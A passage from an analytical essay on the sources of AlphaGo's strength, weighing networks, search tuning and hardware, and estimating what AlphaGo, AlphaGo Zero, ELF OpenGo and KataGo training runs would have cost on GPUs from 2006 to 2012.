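Training one network on two tasks also prevented memorisation. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used the KGS games to train a single network to predict both the human player's next move and the winner. They gave errors in predicting the winner a hundredth of the weight of errors in predicting the move. The network then had to find features of the position that were useful for choosing moves, and it no longer memorised the games' results. So 30 million self-play games were not the only way to get a usable value network. The experiment doesn't prove that anyone could have done the same in 2014, because it came after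 AlphaGo and used a newer network design.

The quality of the self-play games seems to have mattered. Silver and colleagues report that a value network trained on games by the self-play policy worked better in AlphaGo than one trained on games by the imitation policy. For the version that beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind had AlphaGo itself play the training games, with a very short search for each move. It then trained a new value network on those games and repeated the cycle several times, with better play in each round producing better examples for the next. A program limited to existing human games couldn't have improved its data this way, so self-play may have been more important for beating Lee Sedol than for beating Fan Hui.

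Once the method was known, a small group could produce the data. Wu and colleagues generated their 30 million games in about three weeks on four graphics cards, and trained each value network in about two more weeks. They also found that AlphaGo's method wasted information. They trained a network to predict who would own each point of the board and who would have won under different values of komi, as well as the winner. A program with this network won 67.6% of 500 games against the same program with an ordinary value network, a gain of about 130 Elo from the same number of self-play games. AlphaGo won without predicting ownership, an idea Schraudolph and colleagues had used in 1994.

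### Tuned settings and a 2015 machine

A program's settings are tuned to the parts it has, so the drop in strength when a part is removed may overstate that part's value. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind repeatedly tuned AlphaGo's search. The team first tried changing one setting at a time. Testing one value of one setting took 1,000 games, or 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days.

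The AlphaGo team switched to a method that played only 50 games per trial and built a statistical model of the winning rate from all the trials so far. The method used this model to choose the next combination of settings to test. This tuning gained 94 and 103 Elo points in two rounds before the Lee Sedol match. The best values were far from the team's hand-picked ones. The settings affected one another so strongly that the team couldn't have found these values by adjusting one setting at a time, or sometimes even two.

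The ablation is hard to interpret because the reduced versions of AlphaGo may have kept settings chosen for the complete program. DeepMind did reassign the graphics processors, so the version without a value network used all eight for its policy network instead of two. But if its other settings stayed the same, some of the 474 points it lost may reflect bad settings rather than the missing network. Judging by the gains from tuning before the Lee Sedol match, retuning could plausibly have recovered about 100 points, and perhaps more. The versions that played fast games for training data gained between 129 and 300 points from tuning, because the best settings for a quarter of a second per move were very different from those for normal play. Corrections of this size could change whether the value network or the rollouts appear more important, but they wouldn't bring the version without either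 deep network up to the level of the complete program.

Rollouts were worth more than the value network in the ablation, but their contribution was temporary. As DeepMind's networks improved, Chen and colleagues found that tuning kept shifting weight from rollouts to the value network, and the team eventually dropped rollouts. While AlphaGo still used both, it relied more on the value network in the opening and more on rollouts towards the end of the game, when they were accurate because few moves were left to simulate. The best settings gave the two about equal weight around move 150, shortly before most of AlphaGo's games against itself were decided. The 713 points therefore measured how much rollouts helped the value network of October 2015, which was the first of its kind and left a lot for them to correct.

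Tuning also slightly supports the investment explanation. Two rounds of it raised AlphaGo's rating by almost 200 points, close to one KGS rank, without any new idea about Go. A university group could have copied the method, but it would not have had 400 GPUs for testing.

The ablation cannot show whether the networks would have helped on older computers, because every version ran on 2015 hardware. Older chips would have taken longer to evaluate each position, and delay made AlphaGo much weaker. A policy network that evaluated each position in eight orientations took 11.5 times as long as the normal one, and AlphaGo won only 5% of its games with it. The delay therefore removed more than 500 of the 813 Elo points that the policy network added to the complete program.

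## How much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware

AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs when it beat Fan Hui, but even on a single machine it was far stronger than any rival program. Silver and colleagues measured what the extra hardware added by running the same networks on machines of different sizes, with two seconds per move.

### The scaling study

| GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo | Gain over previous row | Wins against the 8-GPU version |
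|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2181 | – | 4% |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2738 | 557 | 41% |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2850 | 112 | 43% |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2890 | 40 | – |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2937 | 47 | 52% |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3079 | 142 | 68% |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3140 | 61 | 77% |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3168 | 28 | 81% |

On one machine, most of the gain from adding GPUs came from the second one. A likely reason is that a single GPU couldn't keep up with the search. It took about 5 milliseconds to run the policy network on one position, so in two seconds it could do roughly 400 evaluations, split between the policy and value networks. In that time, 40 search threads could play tens of thousands of rollouts. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already more than 800 points above Crazy Stone, and going from two to eight added only 152.

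Extra hardware also helped only if the search could use it. With all 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs but a single search thread, AlphaGo scored 2203, hardly more than the one-GPU version. Going from one thread to 32 added 664 points, an average of about 130 per doubling. The gain per doubling fell from 190 points at the start to 89 at the end. In the tests Grace collected, older MCTS programs gained about 100 points per doubling of computation.

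The last four rows of the table are for the distributed version, which kept the search tree on one master machine and sent positions to other machines for rollouts and network evaluations. The small gain from 8 to 64 GPUs probably understates the value of the hardware, because the 64-GPU version had only 12 search threads instead of 40. Returns were clearly low at the top end, where the 280-GPU version won 53% of its games against the 176-GPU version, which is too close to even to show any difference. The ratings are also noisy. The 112-GPU version won 64% of its games against the 176-GPU version, although its rating was 61 points lower. That result rests on roughly two dozen games, and its confidence interval runs from 43% to 80%.

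The study can't show how much AlphaGo gained from more thinking time. Silver and colleagues list the same ratings for the study as for their main tournament, where programs had five seconds per move. In both, the single machine is rated 2890 and the 176-GPU version 3140.

Using 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs added 250 points, about one KGS rank, whereas the two deep networks added 1,433 points on one machine. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* calls the single machine "fairly standard hardware" and the gain from distribution marginal. "Marginal" understates the gain, since the distributed version won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, but distribution did add much less than the networks.

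Whether the single machine would have beaten Fan is less certain. DeepMind's scale rated them about even, but Fan's rating was based on only ten games against the distributed version. That version's 8–2 score is consistent with a lead of anywhere from almost zero to about 500 points, so the single machine could have been anywhere from 260 points weaker than Fan to 260 points stronger. Using 176 GPUs made a win more likely, but nobody knows whether AlphaGo needed them to beat him.

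### AlphaGo and its rivals at equal hardware

Brundage argued from the same study that it was unclear how much AlphaGo had improved on earlier programs at equal hardware. The single-machine version had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, while he found no other Go program using more than about 36 CPUs, and Crazy Stone used no GPUs. With one GPU, he wrote, AlphaGo would be only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps not above the newest experimental Zen. He also noted that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200, which is amateur strength, to well over 3000, which is professional strength. He wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen run on a cluster like AlphaGo's.

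Calling one-GPU AlphaGo "slightly" stronger than Crazy Stone understates the gap, which was 252 Elo points, enough to win about 81% of games. The one-GPU version is also an odd choice for the comparison, because it was the weakest version in the study and a second GPU would have put AlphaGo far ahead.

To make its tournament fair, DeepMind ran every program except distributed AlphaGo on machines with identical specifications, in the best configuration each program supported. But the rival programs couldn't use all 48 CPUs. Crazy Stone used 32, Pachi 16 and Zen 8, and none of them used the GPUs. If each doubling of CPUs added 100 points, using all 48 would have gained Zen about 260 points and Crazy Stone about 60. Both would still have been rated below AlphaGo with one GPU.

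The idle GPUs are a more serious problem for the comparison. One way to allow for them is to estimate how many ordinary processors could have done the same work. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) measured how fast different chips ran six of Google's neural networks. On the two convolutional networks, which included AlphaGo's, one of the two chips on an Nvidia K80 graphics card was only 1.6 and 2.7 times as fast as an 18-core Intel server processor.

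If AlphaGo's GPUs were similar, eight of them were equivalent to 230 to 390 processor cores. Adding the 48 CPUs, counted as one core each, brings the total to roughly 280 to 440. Crazy Stone's core count would have had to double between three and four times to match that, which would have added 300 to 400 points to its rating. AlphaGo would still have been about 600 points ahead, or more than two and a half KGS ranks.

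This estimate is rough because DeepMind didn't name its GPUs, and Jouppi and colleagues ran the K80 below its top speed. If each GPU was worth four times as many cores as assumed, Crazy Stone would gain nearly 200 points more, but AlphaGo would still lead by around 400. Older programs also tend to gain less from each further doubling of cores, which would widen the gap again. Brundage was right that the published ratings mixed hardware with software, but most of AlphaGo's advantage over its rivals probably remains after correcting for hardware.

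The correction also doesn't account for the new design, which made GPUs valuable for Go. Crazy Stone and Zen couldn't have benefited from GPUs in the same way because they had no large networks to run on them. Even GPUs and a policy network together weren't enough to reach AlphaGo's strength, since darkforest had both and finished behind Zen in the January 2016 tournament, where it used 64 GPUs.

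Brundage separately claimed that the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman Go program 10 or 20 years earlier. AlphaGo's lead on equal hardware in 2015 is not evidence against this, because its networks might have been too slow to train or run on older machines.

### Large computers without the networks

If hardware explained AlphaGo's strength, the Go programmers of 2008 would have beaten a professional with the machines of 2015. A match in August 2008 came close to testing this. MoGo played Myungwan Kim on 800 cores, spread over 25 nodes of the Dutch supercomputer Huygens. MCTS is easy to divide among many processors, as Wedd notes on computer-go.info. If processors double in power every two years, those cores were equivalent to about 70 cores from 2015, roughly twice as many as Crazy Stone used in DeepMind's tournament. MoGo still needed nine handicap stones to win.

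On Wedd's scale, that win implies a strength of about 1 kyu, 6½ ranks below Fan Hui. At 230 points per rank and 100 points per doubling, MoGo would have needed 15 more doublings to match Fan, or about 30,000 times as many cores. One game is weak evidence, and a win gives only a rough lower bound on MoGo's strength. But even if MoGo was two ranks stronger than the result implies, it would have needed over a thousand times as many cores. Chip progress from 2008 to 2015 amounts to three and a half doublings, or a rank and a half.

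The MCTS programs of 2015 were much better, but they would also have needed enormous machines to match AlphaGo. Crazy Stone was 1,211 points below the version of AlphaGo that played Fan. Closing that gap at 100 points per doubling would take about 140,000 CPUs, assuming that the gains didn't shrink and that the program could use that many.

More computation helps so little partly because rollouts are biased as well as noisy. Suppose Black wins a game only if two separate groups both survive, and each is safe as long as Black answers an attack correctly. If the rollout policy picks the right answer 70% of the time, both groups survive in only 49% of rollouts, so the game looks even when Black is winning. A faster computer can run 10,000 rollouts instead of 100, which reduces the margin of error from about ten percentage points to about one, but the estimate stays centered on 49%.

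Tree search can correct the error once the right answers are in the stored tree. But White can delay either attack by playing elsewhere first, so the search has to find the same answers again on many branches. With several such fights on the board, there are soon more branches than any computer can search.

Silver and colleagues wrote that evaluation by rollouts was known to be often inaccurate, citing Huang and Müller's *Investigating the limits of Monte-Carlo tree search methods in computer Go* (2013), so they gave AlphaGo a value network. On positions from human games, a single evaluation by the value network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 fast rollouts. More rollouts would hardly have improved that average, because the result of a game is +1 or −1, and the random error of an average over 100 games therefore adds at most 0.01 to the squared error. The rest of the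 error came from the rollouts' bad moves and the unpredictability of the human players.

UCT is guaranteed to find the best move eventually, but at the rates measured between 2008 and 2015, doing so would have required a far more powerful computer than any company could have bought.

### The cost of training

A machine with two GPUs could play strong Go with AlphaGo's networks, but it could not have trained them in a reasonable time. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for each of the three main stages:

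| Stage | Time on 50 GPUs | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, learning from human games | about 3 weeks | 1,050 |
| Policy network, learning from self-play | 1 day | 50 |
| Value network | 1 week | 350 |
| Total | about 29 days | 1,450 |

Training AlphaGo on two GPUs would have taken about two years. A two-hour game on 176 GPUs uses about 15 GPU-days, or 1% of the training total.

The total leaves out the 30 million self-play games that supplied the value network's examples. If each game lasted 200 moves and the policy network took 3 to 5 milliseconds per move, the games would have needed between 200 and 350 GPU-days. In the self-play stage, 50 GPUs played 1.28 million games in a day. At that rate, 30 million games would take nearly 1,200 GPU-days, though that rate includes time spent adjusting the network. So the games probably added between a seventh and four fifths to the total.

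The total computation was higher than this, because DeepMind repeated the self-play stage once it had a value network and must have trained networks that it never used. Testing also took a lot of computation, since trying a single value of one search setting with the team's original method took about 110 GPU-days.

But DeepMind used more computation than the result required. Facebook matched the accuracy of AlphaGo's policy network with about 170 GPU-days on four GPUs, compared with DeepMind's 1,050 GPU-days. The Taiwanese group that rebuilt the value network also used four GPUs to produce its self-play games. These groups may have had faster cards, and the Taiwanese group also had the AlphaGo paper to follow. Still, their figures suggest that a group with four GPUs could have trained networks of this kind in months. The main advantage of DeepMind's 50 GPUs was speed, which let it try more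 designs in the same time.

### TPUs

Hardware got more credit for AlphaGo's strength after Google announced its custom chip, the TPU, in May 2016. Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, wrote that TPUs had powered AlphaGo in the match against Lee Sedol, "enabling it to 'think' much faster and look farther ahead between moves". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the chip AlphaGo's "secret sauce" in that match at a company conference the same day, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (2016). Both men were promoting the chip, and neither gave a figure for how much it had improved AlphaGo's play.

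Google built the TPU to prepare for growth in voice search, not for Go. It had discussed special chips since 2006 but decided that its data centres had enough spare capacity. In 2013 it calculated that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. It then designed and installed a new chip within 15 months. Jouppi and colleagues explain that the chip only runs trained networks, using 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, which takes much less energy and chip space than the usual floating-point arithmetic. Google kept buying GPUs for training.

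The TPU suited AlphaGo's search particularly well. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many inputs together, but a search needs each answer quickly because the result affects which move it tries next. The 2015 AlphaGo therefore sent positions to its GPUs one at a time. On both convolutional networks that Jouppi and colleagues tested, one TPU was about 25 times as fast as one K80 GPU chip. Moving AlphaGo to TPUs took some work. Hurley's *Where does AlphaGo go now?* describes how team member Ioannis Antonoglou had to make the models run well first on GPUs and then on "brand-new TPUs".

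The paper on AlphaGo Zero, also by Silver and colleagues, lists the chips that each version used, along with ratings from a tournament at five seconds per move:

| Version | Best-known opponent | Chips | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | none | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

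DeepMind (2017) identifies Master as the version that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Master used four TPUs in the internal tournament, so it probably played Ke on a similar machine.

AlphaGo didn't need TPUs to reach professional level. It beat Fan Hui, a professional player, without them, although Google already had the chips in its data centres.

The TPUs' role against Lee is less clear. AlphaGo Lee was 595 points stronger than AlphaGo Fan, but it also had larger networks, longer training and better self-play data. If the old GPUs were about as fast as K80 chips, 48 TPUs had seven times the speed of 176 GPUs. The larger networks took about one and a half times as long to run, so AlphaGo Lee would have managed between four and five times as many evaluations per second, or a little over two doublings. In the scaling study, the version with 280 GPUs gained between 40 and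 110 points per doubling of hardware, depending on which smaller distributed version it is compared with. The gain from 64 to 112 GPUs was larger, about 175 points per doubling, but AlphaGo Fan already used more GPUs than that. The faster chips may therefore account for roughly 90 to 240 of the 595 points. They also made the larger networks practical, so part of the remaining gain depended on them too.

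AlphaGo's 4–1 score against Lee corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, though five games are too few to measure it precisely. On GPUs, AlphaGo would still have been a clear favourite if the low estimate of the TPUs' contribution is right, and about even with Lee if the high estimate is. So TPUs may have brought AlphaGo's win forward by some months. DeepMind could also have used more GPUs, but it would have needed about 1,200 to match the 48 TPUs.

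Before the match, Brundage estimated that the October program might reach Lee's level, which he put at around 3500, with only more hardware and time. He extended the scaling study's trend to about five minutes per move. That was generous, since each player had two hours of main time, or about 96 seconds per move in a game of average length. AlphaGo also searched during its opponent's turn, which could have doubled its time per move. This amounts to about six doublings of the study's two seconds. At 40 to 110 points per doubling, the extra time would have taken the 176-GPU version to between 3370 and 3850. The October program might therefore have matched Lee without better networks, or fallen well short.

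Master is strong evidence that superhuman play did not require a huge machine. It used four TPUs, a twelfth as many as AlphaGo Lee, and was rated 1,119 points higher. By the K80 comparison, those four TPUs were equivalent to about 100 GPUs, fewer than AlphaGo had used against Fan. Ratings from games between related programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength, but Master also won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

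AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search and so using only one evaluation per move, was rated 3055, only 89 points below the version that used 176 GPUs to beat Fan Hui. The network had trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games, in which it used search to choose every move. Better training had replaced nearly all the computation that AlphaGo used during play in 2015.

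## Later programs and what they would have cost on earlier hardware

AlphaGo was the first design that worked, and its networks took about 1,450 GPU-days to train, not counting the self-play games. Later programs show how much computation strong Go requires once programmers know better methods, and GPU price records roughly indicate what the same work would have cost in 2008.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without any human games. A single network did the work of AlphaGo's two, giving both move probabilities p and an estimate v of who would win, and the program used no rollouts. Its only input was the stones on the board and the recent moves. Training repeated a loop:

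1. The program plays itself, running a tree search of 1,600 simulations for each move.
2. It records each position, the share π(a) of the simulations that went to each move, and the eventual result z.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The quantity that step 3 reduces is:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a) + a small penalty for large weights

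Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of only 0.1, but the search rates the positions that follow highly and spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. The training target for the move is then 0.5, and training raises the network's probability towards that figure, so the next search starts from a better guess. In AlphaGo's self-play training, by contrast, the only information about a move was whether the player who made it went on to win.

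Silver and colleagues tested the new network design separately from the new training loop. They trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and ran each with the same search. A residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, gained more than 600 Elo points over the older convolutional design. Merging the policy and value networks gained about 600 more, partly because one network evaluation replaced two. All four programs had the same thinking time, so the gains came from design rather than faster chips.

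The same experiments show that human games weren't essential. A network of the new design trained on KGS records predicted 60.4% of human moves, more than any earlier network. The self-taught network was worse at predicting human moves, yet it beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. The short training time is misleading because many games were played in parallel. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma et al., 2019) points out that DeepMind didn't say how many machines played the training games, but the number can be estimated from other figures. At 0.4 seconds per move and about 200 moves per game, 4.9 million games take 390 million seconds, or about 4,500 days. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have had about 1,500 games running at any moment. If each game used four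 TPUs, as the program did in matches, that makes about 6,000 chips. This is close to the 5,000 that DeepMind reported for self-play in AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi.

So AlphaGo Zero needed much less hardware to play than AlphaGo did, and much more to train.

### Two reproductions

Yuandong Tian, a co-author of darkforest, was the first author of Facebook's reproduction, ELF OpenGo. It used 2,000 V100s, Nvidia's datacentre GPU of 2017, for about 16 days and played around 20 million games against itself. Tian and colleagues say it reached superhuman level after nine days.

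An early ELF OpenGo prototype, about 150 Elo points weaker than the final network, played five games against each of four professionals from the world's top 30 and won all 20. It used one V100 GPU and 50 seconds per move, while the professionals had no time limit. Three years earlier, Darkforest had needed 44 GPUs to hold an amateur 5 dan rank. A V100 is much faster than each of those GPUs, but not 44 times as fast, so the prototype was far stronger on less powerful hardware.

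Leela Zero reproduced the method without a company's budget. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the public code came without a trained network, and *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) says that volunteers donated the GPU time to train one. The training took years, and bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of the run. ELF's prototype beat the April 2018 version of Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. Later Leela Zero networks overtook ELF, partly by learning from games that ELF's networks had played.

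These reproductions confirm that the published method worked outside DeepMind. They also suggest that learning Go from scratch took a lot of computation, at least when teams followed the AlphaZero design closely.

### KataGo

KataGo surpassed ELF with about one-fiftieth of the GPU time for training. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that this took 19 days on at most 28 V100s, a total of 1.4 GPU-years against ELF's 74. KataGo also won three 400-game matches against ELF on a single V100, with 60% of the games when both programs ran the same number of simulations per move, and 62% and 64% when both had the same time.

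Six changes account for part of the saving. Wu measured the effect of each by repeating the first two days of training with only that change removed and recording how much longer the program would need to reach the same strength.

| Change | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point, and the score | 1.65 times |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60 times |
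| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Mixing deep and shallow searches | 1.37 times |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing them from the targets | 1.25 times |

KataGo mixed deep and shallow searches to deal with a conflict in AlphaGo Zero's training loop. The value estimate is trained on only one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games, but the move probabilities improve only if the search is deep enough to produce different probabilities from the network's. KataGo ran a full search of 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and it trained only on the full searches. This averages 225 positions per turn, so the same computation gives 2.7 times as many games as searching 600 positions every turn, but a third fewer examples for learning moves.

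Summaries of the whole board help because an ordinary convolutional layer uses input from only a small neighbourhood of each point. In a ko, for instance, a player may not recapture a stone immediately, so the right move depends on whether the player has a threat to make elsewhere on the board.

The six savings multiply to about 9.1, well short of 50. Wu suspects the true figure is higher, because several changes were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. Differences in engineering may explain some of the rest. KataGo also started with a small network and moved to larger ones, as Leela Zero had, so its early games took very little compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) says KataGo improved efficiency by "several orders of magnitude" over programs such as ELF, but Wu's own comparison supports less than two.

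The early stages matter more here than the final result, because the question is what it took to match a professional.

| Network (blocks × filters) | Days | V100 GPU-days, roughly | Elo compared with ELF | Wu's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 0.75 | 15 | −1276 | strong or top amateur |
| 10 × 128 | 1.75 | 35 | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 × 192 | 7.5 | 190 | −329 | superhuman |
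| 20 × 256 | 19 | 510 | +76 | superhuman |

The descriptions of playing strength are informal, since the ratings come from games against other programs. If they are about right, KataGo went from random moves to professional strength in 35 GPU-days. Wu adds that several people had already used the code to reach strong amateur level in days on a single GPU. Later KataGo networks took more than 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, but by then the aim was no longer to beat human players.

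### Exchanging playing compute for training compute

A team with slow chips can choose how to divide its computation between training a network and searching during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then had them play with searches of different sizes.

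Ten times as much training compute raised a network's rating by about 500 Elo points. It also let the program play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, for example by searching 10 positions instead of 150. This saving was limited by the minimum of one evaluation per move.

This matters on old hardware because a program has only a minute or two for each move in a match, while its developers can train it for months. If Go behaves like Hex, the weak machines of 2008 would have been less of a handicap during a match than AlphaGo's 176 GPUs suggest. The exact rate at which training can replace search may differ in Go, since Jones used small boards and searches of no more than 512 positions. ELF's final network still gained around 200 Elo points each time its search was doubled.

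### Pricing the training runs

GPU-days are a poor unit for comparing computation across years, because a 2017 GPU does far more in a day than a 2008 GPU. Counting arithmetic operations avoids this problem.

For AlphaGo, take 2,000 GPU-days, which includes a middling allowance for the self-play games. DeepMind didn't name its GPUs, so assume a peak of 4 trillion operations per second, typical of datacentre chips of the time, and that training achieved a quarter of it:

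2,000 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10^12 × 0.25 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 operations

For KataGo it is safer to count network evaluations first. A network with 20 blocks has 40 main layers of 256 filters. Each filter multiplies 3 × 3 × 256 inputs at each of the board's 361 points, so an evaluation takes about 8.5 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 17 billion operations. ELF's 20 million games, at 200 moves and 1,600 simulations per move, come to 5.1 trillion evaluations after the 20% that Wu deducts for repeated positions. KataGo used about a fiftieth of that:

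100 billion evaluations × 17 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 operations

Spread over 513 GPU-days, this total works out to about 38 trillion operations per second for each V100. That is more than twice the chip's peak of roughly 15 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so KataGo almost certainly used its faster 16-bit circuits. Nvidia had only recently introduced these, adding 16-bit support in 2016 and the specialised Tensor Cores in 2017 (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

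KataGo's full run took a quarter of AlphaGo's GPU-days but ten times its operations, so much of the apparent saving came from better chips. KataGo did reach professional level with fewer operations than AlphaGo, and without human games. Wu puts the first two days of the run at 2.5 billion evaluations of the large network, or about 4.3 × 10^19 operations, a quarter of AlphaGo's total.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the 32-bit speed a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for datacentre GPUs imply almost the same rate, with speed doubling every 1.67 years and price every 5.03. In a chart of Epoch's data by Steven Ponce, the GeForce GTX 280 of 2008 offered roughly 500 million operations per second per dollar, in 2024 dollars. Applying Epoch's trend to that starting level gives about 285 million in 2006,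 880 million in 2010 and 1.5 billion in 2012.

The last assumption is that a team buys enough cards to finish in a year and again gets a quarter of their peak speed. In 2008, each dollar would have bought 500 million operations per second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.25, or about 3.9 × 10^15 operations. AlphaGo's training would therefore have cost 1.7 × 10^20 / 3.9 × 10^15, or about $43,000. The table applies the same method to the other runs. For AlphaGo Zero and ELF, it uses their published numbers of games and 17 billion operations per evaluation.

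| Training run | Operations | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, to professional level | 4.3 × 10^19 | $19,000 | $11,000 | $6,000 | $3,500 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 1.7 × 10^20 | $76,000 | $43,000 | $25,000 | $14,000 |
| KataGo, full run | 1.7 × 10^21 | $760,000 | $430,000 | $250,000 | $140,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 2.7 × 10^22 | $12 million | $6.8 million | $3.9 million | $2.2 million |
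| ELF OpenGo | 8.7 × 10^22 | $39 million | $22 million | $13 million | $7 million |

These are prices for graphics cards alone, in 2024 dollars. A university group could have afforded the graphics cards for the programs in the first two rows in 2008, if it had known how to build them. The 2006 column is more hypothetical than the others because CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general programs on its GPUs, didn't exist until 2007, as a commenter quoted by Epoch points out.

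The choice of price trend makes little difference, because the starting level is from 2008, close to the other years. The 2012 prices would be a fifth higher with the slower rate that Epoch AI found for the best-value GPUs, a doubling every 2.95 years, and 40% lower with the doubling every 1.7 years that it measured for AI chips since 2023.

Other assumptions matter more:

- Starting level: the price of 2008 rests on one card read from one chart. If that card was twice as good a bargain as the hardware a team could really have used, every price doubles.
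- Efficiency: if programmers in 2008 got 10% of peak speed instead of 25%, prices rise 2.5 times. AlphaGo's row is less sensitive, because it assumes 25% for DeepMind too. The value network's training suggests that DeepMind may have been nearer 10%, in which case AlphaGo needed fewer operations and the two errors cancel.
- Running costs: Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) warns that figures of this kind leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. These, along with the rest of the computers, might double the total.
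- Deadline: finishing in three months instead of a year takes four times as many cards.

If all four had been unfavorable, AlphaGo's training would have cost 40 times as much, or $1.7 million in 2008. A large company could have afforded that, but most university groups could not.

Playing speed wouldn't have ruled out a match either. KataGo's professional-level network needs about 2.1 billion operations per evaluation, so a search of 1,600 positions takes 3.4 trillion. A $1,000 graphics card from 2008, running at a quarter of its peak speed, would have needed 27 seconds, well within the time available per move in a two-hour game. AlphaGo's design needed more computation, but its single-machine version was rated close to Fan Hui when given five seconds per move. A two-hour game allows about 19 times as long per move, which would roughly make up for processors ten times slower.

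### The objection from hindsight

Nobody had these recipes in 2008. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that researchers couldn't have found them until hardware was so cheap that failed experiments cost almost nothing. By gwern's account, researchers with the right techniques could have produced impressive neural networks years earlier on existing supercomputers, and the results would have justified more investment. But finding those techniques took many failed prototypes, and nobody would pay to run those on a supercomputer. Neural networks also performed worse than simpler methods on small computers, which discouraged researchers from trying larger networks.

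Go fits this account quite well, since the small network of 2008 predicted expert moves no better than Coulom's patterns.

KataGo's development also shows how much computation goes into finding out what works. Wu's published comparisons include ten reduced runs of about two days each on 19 or 20 GPUs. Together they took nearly 400 GPU-days, three quarters as many as the main run. On the assumptions above, a team in 2008 could have done all ten in a year with $110,000 of hardware. But it would have got one result every five weeks instead of every two days, and slow feedback makes it harder to recover from a wrong guess.

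Wu also began with AlphaGo Zero's design, which DeepMind had needed a far larger run to demonstrate. Silver and colleagues had chosen the search settings for that run using a network from a preliminary run. A team in 2008 that followed the historical path from AlphaGo to KataGo would have spent over $7 million on cards, even if every run had succeeded at the first attempt.

Beating a professional didn't require the whole path, though. Suppose, as a guess, that finding AlphaGo's design took as much computation as 100 full training runs. The hardware would then have cost about $4.3 million in 2008 and $1.4 million in 2012. Training the finished design was within an academic budget in 2008, but finding it probably required a corporate one.

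Supercomputers big enough for dozens of trials existed in 2008. MoGo used 800 cores of one for its match in August that year. If each core had a peak speed of 20 billion operations per second, and training achieved a quarter of that, those cores could have trained KataGo to professional level in about four months. The fastest supercomputer of that year, at roughly 10^15 operations per second, could have done it in two days.

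But gwern already grants this. The dispute is over whether anyone would have given such a machine to a Go project for months of work that would probably fail. A match takes only an afternoon, and MCTS had already been shown to work, whereas large neural networks for Go had no comparable record. The objection is therefore partly about investment, since cheap hardware helped by removing the need to persuade a sponsor.

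Go programmers could also, in principle, have developed self-play learning on the 9 by 9 board, which they already used for testing, and moved to the full board once it worked. Jones found that results on small Hex boards predicted the computation needed on larger ones. His largest runs, on a 9 by 9 Hex board, used at most about 10^17 operations, which a $1,000 graphics card from 2008 could have done in roughly nine days.

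Small trials can mislead, however. Three of KataGo's improvements, including the whole-board layers, had little effect early in training and became valuable only later, so a researcher limited to short runs might have discarded them. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training on limited hardware that takes KataGo as its closest precedent, also cautions that how useful such methods are depends on the game.

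However, finding improvements didn't always take a long search. Wu mostly guessed how much weight to give KataGo's additional predictions, because he could do only a limited number of test runs, and the guesses worked immediately. Several of the ideas were also old, since earlier programs had predicted ownership and the opponent's reply and used Go-specific inputs. By Wu's measurements, these three ideas together made training 3.3 times faster.

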